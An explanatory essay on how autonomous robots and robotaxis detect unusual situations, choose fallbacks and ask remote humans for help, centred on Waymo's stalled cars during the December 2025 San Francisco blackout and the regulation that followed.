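A third kind of monitor checks the robot's choice of action instead of the scene. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a statistical method called conformal prediction in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should ask a person. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.

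These confidences may be badly wrong, so the researchers first calibrate them on N situations for which they know the right answer. For each situation they calculate

κ = 1 − confidence in the right answer

They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the cut-off q, where ε is the error rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 situations and an error rate of 15%, this is the 341st score. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q, which is 0.2 if q is 0.8. If its confidence is then 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, it keeps both and asks which to use. If the values are 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

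The method comes with a guarantee:

P(the right answer is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the lowest 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This bound holds however poor the model's confidences are, because a worse model leaves more options and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the share of kitchen tasks in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

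With a target of 85%, the real kitchen robot chose a correct plan in 87% of the trials and completed the task in 76%, compared with 51% without help. Completion was lower than plan accuracy because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan and that the person answers correctly.

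The condition about the source of new situations matters most for the frame problem. It requires old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call this condition hard to verify and often violated. *Foundational World Models* lists reasons why robots violate it: successive sensor readings depend on each other, parts wear out, sensors drift and surroundings change. A robot's response to new safety margins can also violate it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that adopting new margins changes how robots behave, which can change the errors that the margins were based on.

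Even when the condition holds, the 85% is an average across situations. If 1% of situations are of a rare kind, the robot could exclude the right answer in all of them and still reach 85% overall, provided it did slightly better on the rest. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found a similar weakness in medical images. The guarantee failed for individual classes, and it failed overall when the mix of classes changed. A robot that moves to a new home may well meet a different mix of situations.

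### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is outside the robot's model. A monitor catches 99% of these scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million scenes, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 that are outside the model and raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900.

P(outside the model | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. With the 4% false-alarm rate from the boat test and the same share of unusual scenes, about 1 alarm in 400 would be real.

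*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.2% accuracy for a robot that detects hazards, but that single figure doesn't separate missed hazards from false alarms. In the example above, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

Engineers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor then misses more of the real cases. With invented but plausible numbers, a million scenes might divide up like this:

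| Threshold | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Medium | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| High | 60 | 100 | 38% |

A very low false-alarm rate is also hard to guarantee. With 400 successful runs for calibration, the conformal method can guarantee at best a rate of 1 in 401 per run. To guarantee 1 in 10,000, engineers need 9,999 successful runs, all under the conditions in which the robot will work.

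A slower second check helps filter out false alarms. If a vision-language model dismissed 95% of the false alarms at the low threshold and kept 95% of the real ones, about 94 real alarms and 500 false ones would remain, so about 1 in 6 would be real. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if they use the same camera.

The right threshold also depends on what the robot does when the alarm goes off. At the low threshold there are 101 false alarms for each real one. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if responding to a real one prevents more than 101 times the harm that a needless response causes. Easing off the accelerator might meet that standard, but emergency braking in dense traffic might not. A designer can therefore use a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for drastic ones. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe addressed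 the same problem more crudely, since it delayed the response to real emergencies as well as to false alarms.

The share of unusual scenes isn't constant either. During a flood it might rise to 1 in 100, and then half of the alarms from the same monitor would be real. A robot could give its alarms more weight during a flood, but that again requires it to identify what kind of situation it is in.

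### Choosing a fallback

After an alarm, the robot still has to do something. Each of the usual fallbacks relies on a belief about the scene:

| Fallback | What has to be true | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The hazard is less serious at low speed | Deep water ahead, or fast traffic close behind |
| Stop | The robot's present position is safe | On a railway crossing, in an ambulance's way, or with a pan over a lit burner |
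| Pull over | There is a clear path to a safer place | Someone is under the car, or the roadside is flooded |
| Ask a human | The situation can wait, and the person can see what matters | A fire is spreading, or the hazard is out of the cameras' view |

The Waymo in San Antonio slowed down for water it should have stayed out of, and the Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Stopping can be a problem even when the car is in no danger. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo at the scene of a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat. He then spent nearly a minute in contact with Waymo while he switched off the automated driving and steered the car into a parking garage.

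Christensen and colleagues measured how often a fixed fallback is good enough. They collected 40 harbour scenes with four kinds of hazard: a fire, a person in the water, a flag that warns of divers, and a sign with special instructions. For each scene, at least 11 people marked which of several short manoeuvres they found acceptable. A manoeuvre counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them agreed.

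Staying in place was acceptable in only 45% of the scenes, and always keeping to starboard in 50%. The best vision-language model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68%, but with only 40 scenes the plausible range is 52% to 80%. It took 16 seconds on average, while a faster setting took 6.7 seconds and reached 60%. The researchers chose scenes in which the meaning of an object matters, so stopping would presumably do better in everyday trouble such as a failed sensor. Stronger models have appeared since.

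The models were better at describing the scenes than at choosing what to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best descriptions scored 0.87 on average for naming the hazard, its implications and a sensible general response. A model could write that the boat should keep well clear of divers and then pick a numbered path that went too close to them. In other cases the models missed the hazard, especially the small diver flags, and still gave generic advice to slow down and keep clear.

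The delay also matters because the boat has to do something while the model runs. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does part of the work in advance. During normal operation, a vision-language model occasionally looks for places the robot could retreat to and stores their coordinates for use when an alarm comes. These can go out of date, as in the example of the cup on the table, so the robot also has to notice if, say, a van has since parked in the chosen spot.

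FORTRESS also has to check whether a newly generated fallback is safe. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), FORTRESS treats a fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure. This is the closed-world assumption again, since a kind of failure that nobody has recorded counts as safe.

### One question to a remote assistant

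Asking a person seems to avoid the problem, because the person can interpret the scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the company's system to phoning a friend. The car sends a question, and an agent answers it using live images from the car's outside cameras. The question may be narrow, like the one about the school bus in Austin. At a dark traffic light, the car may ask for confirmation that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. An agent can also suggest a lane or path.

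The link to a remote agent is quick. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so sending a question and an answer over the slower link takes about half a second. The agent also needs time to understand a scene they have just seen, and the wait depends on how many other cars need help.

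Waymo says the car makes the final decision. The company's remote agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. Hawkins reports in *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* that Tesla was the only one of the seven companies Senator Ed Markey questioned in 2026 to say it lets remote staff control the vehicle.

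Koopman disputes the line between advice and driving in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that a single input can be enough to make someone a driver, even without a steering wheel or pedals. On his reading, a Waymo that requests help could count as a car under human supervision for a few tens of seconds. The Austin case supports him in practice, whether or not the agent was legally a driver, because the agent's answer determined what the car did.

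All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that the NTSB's investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. There is also reason to expect such a safeguard to fail when it matters. To reject the agent's wrong answer in Austin, the car would have had to recognize that the bus was loading children, in which case it wouldn't have needed to request help. The software can reject advice that conflicts with something it detects clearly, such as a wall across the suggested path, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation of the scene.

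A request for help also depends on the car detecting its own uncertainty. The robot in the microwave example asks only if at least two options survive the cut-off, so it doesn't ask when its model is confidently wrong. Figures on how often robotaxis ask for help, and how often the answers are wrong, would help show how well this works, but according to Hawkins the companies won't say how often their remote staff intervene.

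## When several unusual circumstances coincide

A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds need it at once. For example, a remote agent can help a car at a dark traffic light only if the agent is free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and so many Waymo cars requested help at dark traffic lights that some stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

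People often call such scenes chaotic, a word that can mean three different things. A robot's rules can conflict, so that every available action breaks at least one of them. A small difference in what a robot senses can lead to a very different action. Many robots that each behave sensibly can still get in each other's way. Conflicting rules and robots obstructing each other have both caused trouble on public roads, while the evidence of extreme sensitivity to small differences is weaker.

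Any robot with a cut-off will sometimes switch abruptly. With its cut-off at 0.2, the kitchen robot asks about the metal bowl if it scores 0.21, and goes ahead with the plastic one if that scores 0.19. In Tempe, Uber's software changed its prediction of where the woman was going when it changed her label. Mathematical chaos requires more than an abrupt switch, because small differences must keep growing. If a difference of 10 cm doubled every second, it would be about 100 metres after ten seconds. A car that steers back towards the middle of its lane shrinks the difference instead. Investigators can't tell from the log of a single incident which of these happened. They would have to replay the scene many times in a simulator with tiny changes.

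### Three rules and an ambulance

Suppose a robotaxi has three rules: yield to an ambulance, don't cross a red light, and don't block a junction. It is first in line at a red light on a narrow street when an ambulance comes up behind it. The road beyond the junction is full, so the car can let the ambulance through only by crossing the red light and stopping in the junction, which breaks the other two rules.

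If the planner treats all three rules as absolute, it finds no permitted action and probably falls back on stopping. But the car has already stopped, so the fallback holds up the ambulance, and the planner has never compared staying put with moving.

The simplest repair is to rank the rules, but either order works in some situations and fails in others. If making way for the ambulance outranks stopping at a red light, the car pulls forward even when a lorry is crossing at speed. If the red light outranks the ambulance, the car stays put at three in the morning with no other traffic in sight and a patient in the ambulance. Adding "never risk a collision" as the top rule doesn't help either, because every movement carries some risk, so the car would never move.

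A designer can instead give each violation a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 per second for holding up the ambulance, 0.2 per second for standing in the junction, and 1,000 for a collision. The light will stay red for another 30 seconds, so the penalty for waiting is 30. The penalty for moving is 6 for blocking the junction, plus 1,000 times the probability of a collision. If the car can see that the crossing road is empty and the probability is 0.1%, the total penalty for moving is 7, so the car should move. If a parked van hides the crossing road and the probability is 5%, the total is 56 and the car should wait.

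This gives the right answer in both scenes, but it needs an accurate probability. The car moves if it estimates the risk at 2.3% and waits at 2.5%, so a small error near the threshold can reverse the decision. The calculation also includes only what the designers thought of, so it leaves out a police officer standing in the junction with a hand up to stop the car.

Waymo's school-bus failure in 2025 was a real conflict of this kind, because the rule against holding up a bus overrode the rule for stopping. The blackout involved another conflict. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes a car at an unlit traffic light as choosing between caution, which may obstruct traffic, and driving through so that others can move.

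### One cause, many unusual conditions

Unusual conditions coincide more often than they would if they were independent, because one event can cause several of them. For example, if widespread dark traffic lights, police directing traffic by hand, and long waits for remote assistance each occurred independently on 1% of days, all three would coincide on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years.

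Now suppose that a large power cut happens on 0.5% of days and has a 90% chance of causing each condition. Each condition still occurs on 1% of days, with unrelated causes accounting for the remaining cases. All three then coincide on about 0.36% of days (0.005 × 0.9³), or once every nine months. Someone who estimated this from the individual frequencies alone would be too low by a factor of more than 3,000.

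The conditions also affect many cars at once. If each of 1,000 cars has trouble 1% of the time, independently of the others, about ten need help at any moment, and a small team can cope. If a shared cause gives all 1,000 cars trouble during the same 1% of the time, the average is the same, but the team is overwhelmed for about four days a year and has nothing to do for the rest.

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E caused the San Francisco power cut on the Saturday before Christmas. Traffic lights went dark, police had to direct traffic at junctions, and congestion spread. Fire crews and ambulances had more work and were slowed by traffic. According to Fortune (2025), one resident was calling an Uber to the airport because his train station wasn't operating. The power also failed at some of Waymo's own facilities. These are all ordinary effects of a blackout, and a designer who tried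 to list such effects in advance could have thought of most of them.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. The cars occasionally request confirmation from a remote agent. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Waymo published three days after the power cut, explains that the company added these requests out of caution during its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts.

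State regulators at the California Public Utilities Commission asked for details. At a conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline and cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later it disclosed both in a filing (Waymo (2026)). Together with the text messages that the Chronicle obtained between the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, the filing gives this sequence:

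| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | First traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 16:00 | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 17:46 | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire truck |
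| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 20:24 | Mawakana texts Lurie that all the reported locations are clear |

#### What the figures count

Most accounts of that day include three numbers, and some get the units wrong. The first comes from Waymo's December statement that its cars had "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) took this to mean 7,000 traffic lights that the power cut had knocked out. The figure is almost certainly the number of times Waymo's cars crossed a junction with dark signals, because San Francisco has only somewhere over a thousand junctions with traffic lights, and many cars would have crossed the same ones.

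There were 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside assistance. Only 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, so the average was about 1.9 events per vehicle, though some vehicles may have stopped many times and others never. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, was therefore wrong to write after a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled.

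Waymo adds that some of these stops were unrelated to dark lights, for example when a car waited behind another stationary vehicle. It also argues that nobody can tell whether a car needed assistance without reviewing each stop by hand. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 therefore doesn't give a failure rate for dark junctions.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or responders had to retrieve the vehicle in the rest, which were at most 63 cases by that percentage and at least 63 by the city's count. Some of these vehicles had parked out of the way of traffic, so not every retrieval cleared a blocked road. The figures don't include how long the other 1,530 stops lasted beyond the first two minutes. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic or its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

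#### Blocked responders

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's filing mentions only two cases in which responders moved a car. The two counts are compatible because a car can delay an ambulance without responders moving it.

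The city also had trouble reaching Waymo, which took almost an hour to respond in one case. A deputy fire chief described a Waymo that entered an area it was supposed to avoid, where his crew was already working, and a firefighter had to leave the job to deal with the car (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps".

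#### Software or operations

In the first days, several experts suspected that the power cut had also disrupted the mobile phone network and cut the cars off from their remote agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might instead have rejected the agents' recommendations, or that the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's account fits this last explanation best, since the company blames a spike in requests and the resulting backlog, though it doesn't describe how it sorted them.

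Philip Koopman told Fortune that this didn't look like a failure of the cars' software. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since cars that couldn't handle dark traffic lights would not have managed so many. The timeline also supports it, because Waymo kept taking passengers for almost an hour after requests for help surged.

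However, operations and software are not clearly separate here, because the decision to request confirmation and stand still until it comes is part of how the car drives. Smith makes a related point about the industry's scale of automation. A level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. He argues that level 3 may be the better description if a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

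The confirmation rule also depended on an agent answering promptly, an assumption that wasn't in any car's model of the scene. The assumption held while the fleet was small and the power cuts were local. But a single car at a dark junction could not detect that hundreds of others had sent the same request. In terms of the qualification problem, the rule lacked an exception for when many other cars were also waiting for confirmation.

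#### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it now receives an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the hearing that in such a region the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo has also given its emergency dispatchers more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

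William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had not needed the extra check. Whether dropping it makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents had correctly answered "no", a figure Waymo's filing doesn't include. If agents nearly always confirmed the car's plan, the check held up traffic while preventing few mistakes.

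The changes are also specific to dark traffic lights. The alert responds to one kind of request, and the regional message helps only once someone has recognised a blackout. An earthquake might also damage roads and bring down wires, and telling the cars to cross dark junctions more decisively could then be wrong at some of them.

### How a small rise in requests can stop a fleet

A simple queueing example shows how quickly a shortage of remote staff can build up. The numbers are invented because Waymo hasn't published its own. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 25 operators who can each handle 60 requests an hour, or 1,500 in total.

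On an ordinary day, each car sends one request per hour of driving. The 1,000 cars together send at most 1,000 requests an hour, which leaves the operators a third of their time to spare. During a blackout, each car sends four requests per hour of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, far more than the operators can answer.

The number doesn't stay at 4,000, though, because a car that is waiting for a reply sends no new requests. Cars keep stopping until those still moving send only as many requests as the operators can answer:

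moving cars × 4 = 1,500

So 375 cars are moving and 625 are waiting. The operators release 1,500 cars an hour, or 25 a minute, so a car that joins the 625 waits about 25 minutes. It then drives for 15 minutes on average before it has to wait again.

| Requests per hour of driving | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 984 | about 16 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 750 | 250 | 10 minutes |
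| 4 | 375 | 625 | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 250 | 750 | 30 minutes |

The change from one request an hour to two matters most. The fleet can handle up to about one and a half requests an hour with hardly any delay, but beyond that the waiting time jumps. A company that watched only its average reply time would have had almost no warning in the months before the jump.

The backlog also forms quickly. If the rate jumps to four, about 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes and about 540 after half an hour. If a manager takes half an hour to confirm that something is wrong, most of the fleet is already waiting by then.

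The company would need 67 operators instead of 25 to answer all 4,000 requests, and most would be idle on ordinary days. Halving the time per request would help almost as much, because the 25 operators could then answer 3,000 an hour, leaving 250 cars waiting five minutes each. A regional message like the one Waymo introduced reduces the number of requests instead, and the fleet would be back to normal if it removed three-quarters of them.

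The company could also take cars off the road. In this example, the 25 operators can support about 375 moving cars during the blackout, however large the fleet is. If the company parks the other 625 at the kerb or in depots, just as many cars keep moving and the rest no longer stand in junctions. This is the strongest argument for Koopman's view that Waymo should have stopped earlier.

Real queues can be worse than this one. The calculation assumes that each car's requests are independent of the others, but a stopped car can block the car behind it, which may then need help too. Smith noticed in the images from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Helping the second car first achieves nothing, because it still can't move. If the operators answer in order of arrival, a car in front of an ambulance waits 25 minutes like the others. Moving that car to the front of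 the queue would barely delay the rest, but someone first has to know that there is an ambulance.

### Jams without a blackout

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco, though there was no power cut. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* places them near the Presidio and Crissy Field, on the city's northern shore, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and had to wait for a tow truck. *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the stranded cars added to gridlock that delayed thousands of people and the city's shuttle buses.

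Again one cause, the July 4 holiday, had several effects. A large crowd left at the same time, traffic slowed to a crawl, and trips took longer than the cars' batteries allowed for. A car that runs out of charge blocks a lane, which lengthens the trips of the cars behind it and drains their batteries further. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that there were also lit fireworks on the road that evening.

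Reports on the 4 July jam don't mention a backlog of requests, so the changes Waymo made after the blackout may have had no bearing on it. Faster replies would not have recharged the cars' batteries. The fireworks were also much easier to foresee than a substation fire, since the city holds them on the same date every year. Waymo pointed out that its fleet had coped with other large events, including the football World Cup, but that shows only that a large crowd isn't always enough to cause a jam.

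Wang's report describes a video of a smaller incident from December 2025, widely called a "standoff", in which three Waymos block a residential street in San Francisco. Two of them appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it sensed the other two. It is reasonable for a car to stop after a collision or behind two cars that block the road, but together these stops closed the street.

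Computer scientists use "deadlock" for a situation in which each participant waits for another to move first. Waiting longer never helps, unlike in the queue, where every car eventually gets a reply and more staff make the wait shorter. Four polite drivers who arrive together at a four-way stop can deadlock until one of them waves another through. The video doesn't show whether the three Waymos were waiting for each other in this way, since the two that had touched may have been following a rule to stay put after a crash.

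Shared software can also stop many cars at once when nothing unusual is happening on the road, whereas large numbers of human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same time. In 2026, a system failure stopped around 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu in the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic. China then suspended new robotaxi licences. The details of this incident need caution because the only account used here is second-hand, from a Semafor newsletter quoted by a reader on the journalist Marc Gunther's blog.

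### What the city records contain

In late 2026 the magazine Fast Company reviewed hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the review, reports that during the blackout six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. While emergency calls were up 40%, dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls.

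The review found that such problems continued after the blackout. San Francisco's bus drivers recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars. The city's emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month, including traffic jams, cars in bicycle lanes and collisions with two dogs. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. In Austin, police described cars that didn't recognise funeral processions or drove into areas officers had closed. One nearly collided with a lorry and then froze in the middle of a junction. Officers there have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it contact Waymo's support staff.

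An Austin officer said that the cars don't always cause problems, but that the problems they do cause are much harder to deal with than those involving a human driver. This matches what happened in the blackout, when most crossings went well but the few that didn't took up the time of people who had other work. Crash rates, which favour Waymo, don't measure that kind of burden.

Like the complaints and videos that CNN collected, these records can't show how common the problems are. Dozens of logged incidents a month may be few compared with the roughly 500,000 paid rides Waymo completes each week across 15 US cities, but the records omit delays that nobody reported. Waymo could settle much of this with its own data. But according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a transport campaigner, the company's reports to the state still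 redact where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long.

### What regulators and cities have required

Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rule-making. Koopman and Cummings disagreed. According to Cyprus Mail, both wanted companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. Cummings also wanted federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure.

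California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the driving permits, adopted new rules in 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can send an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that a company can lose its permit for violations, and that responders must have access to a manual override. Police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

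These rules address Waymo's communication with the city more directly than its communication with its cars. The 30-second limit on answering responders' calls would have greatly helped a dispatcher who waited almost an hour, but the jams came from slow replies to the cars. The two-minute limit covers the company's order to leave, which a car stuck behind other stopped cars can't obey.

The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to CDLLife. Fleet size matters most for the queue, because 25 operators who can support 375 cars in a blackout can't support 1,000.

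After the jams of 4 July, Mayor Lurie, who had earlier championed Waymo, wrote to the state's regulators with a stricter proposal: "Prove it before you deploy it." Companies would have to show in tests and exercises that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, reroute service in an emergency, share live data with local agencies and withstand unusually heavy traffic. These tests would have to include many cars and the remote staff together, because a car that passes on its own can still fail when it is one of 800 in operation.

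On 14 August, a month after the letter, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California without waiting for such tests (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would expand gradually. The DMV demanded proof only in November, after repeated failures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company must show that its corrections work before its cars can return to the state's freeways. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo tried to pass police cars on Interstate 280 while they were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them.

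Cities have less power. In Texas the state regulates driverless cars, so Austin's officials can do little more than forward residents' complaints to Waymo. According to GSMinfo, Waymo declined to attend a public meeting of Austin's council after its cars entered an area closed because of a mass shooting. The company says it regularly meets officials and emergency services in private. San Francisco now uses geofences, which are virtual boundaries, to keep the cars away from large events. New York let Waymo's testing permits expire, and Minneapolis's council wants a human observer in the front seat.

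Soon afterwards, a storm in San Francisco again caused many unusual conditions at once. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that one Waymo blocked a flooded junction near the Panhandle, a park in the middle of the city, and another stood disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a third that stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, forcing other cars to drive around it. In San Antonio seven months earlier, a car had driven on into the water. The San Francisco cars stopped, which is safer for passengers, but they blocked the road.

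Waymo paused its service at about 11 am, after the first cars got stuck. It apparently acted sooner for another storm. NewsBreak's *Waymo pauses robotaxis for major storm*, a summary written partly with AI tools, reports that the company stopped service in San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay ahead of the rain, to help keep the roads clear for emergency crews.
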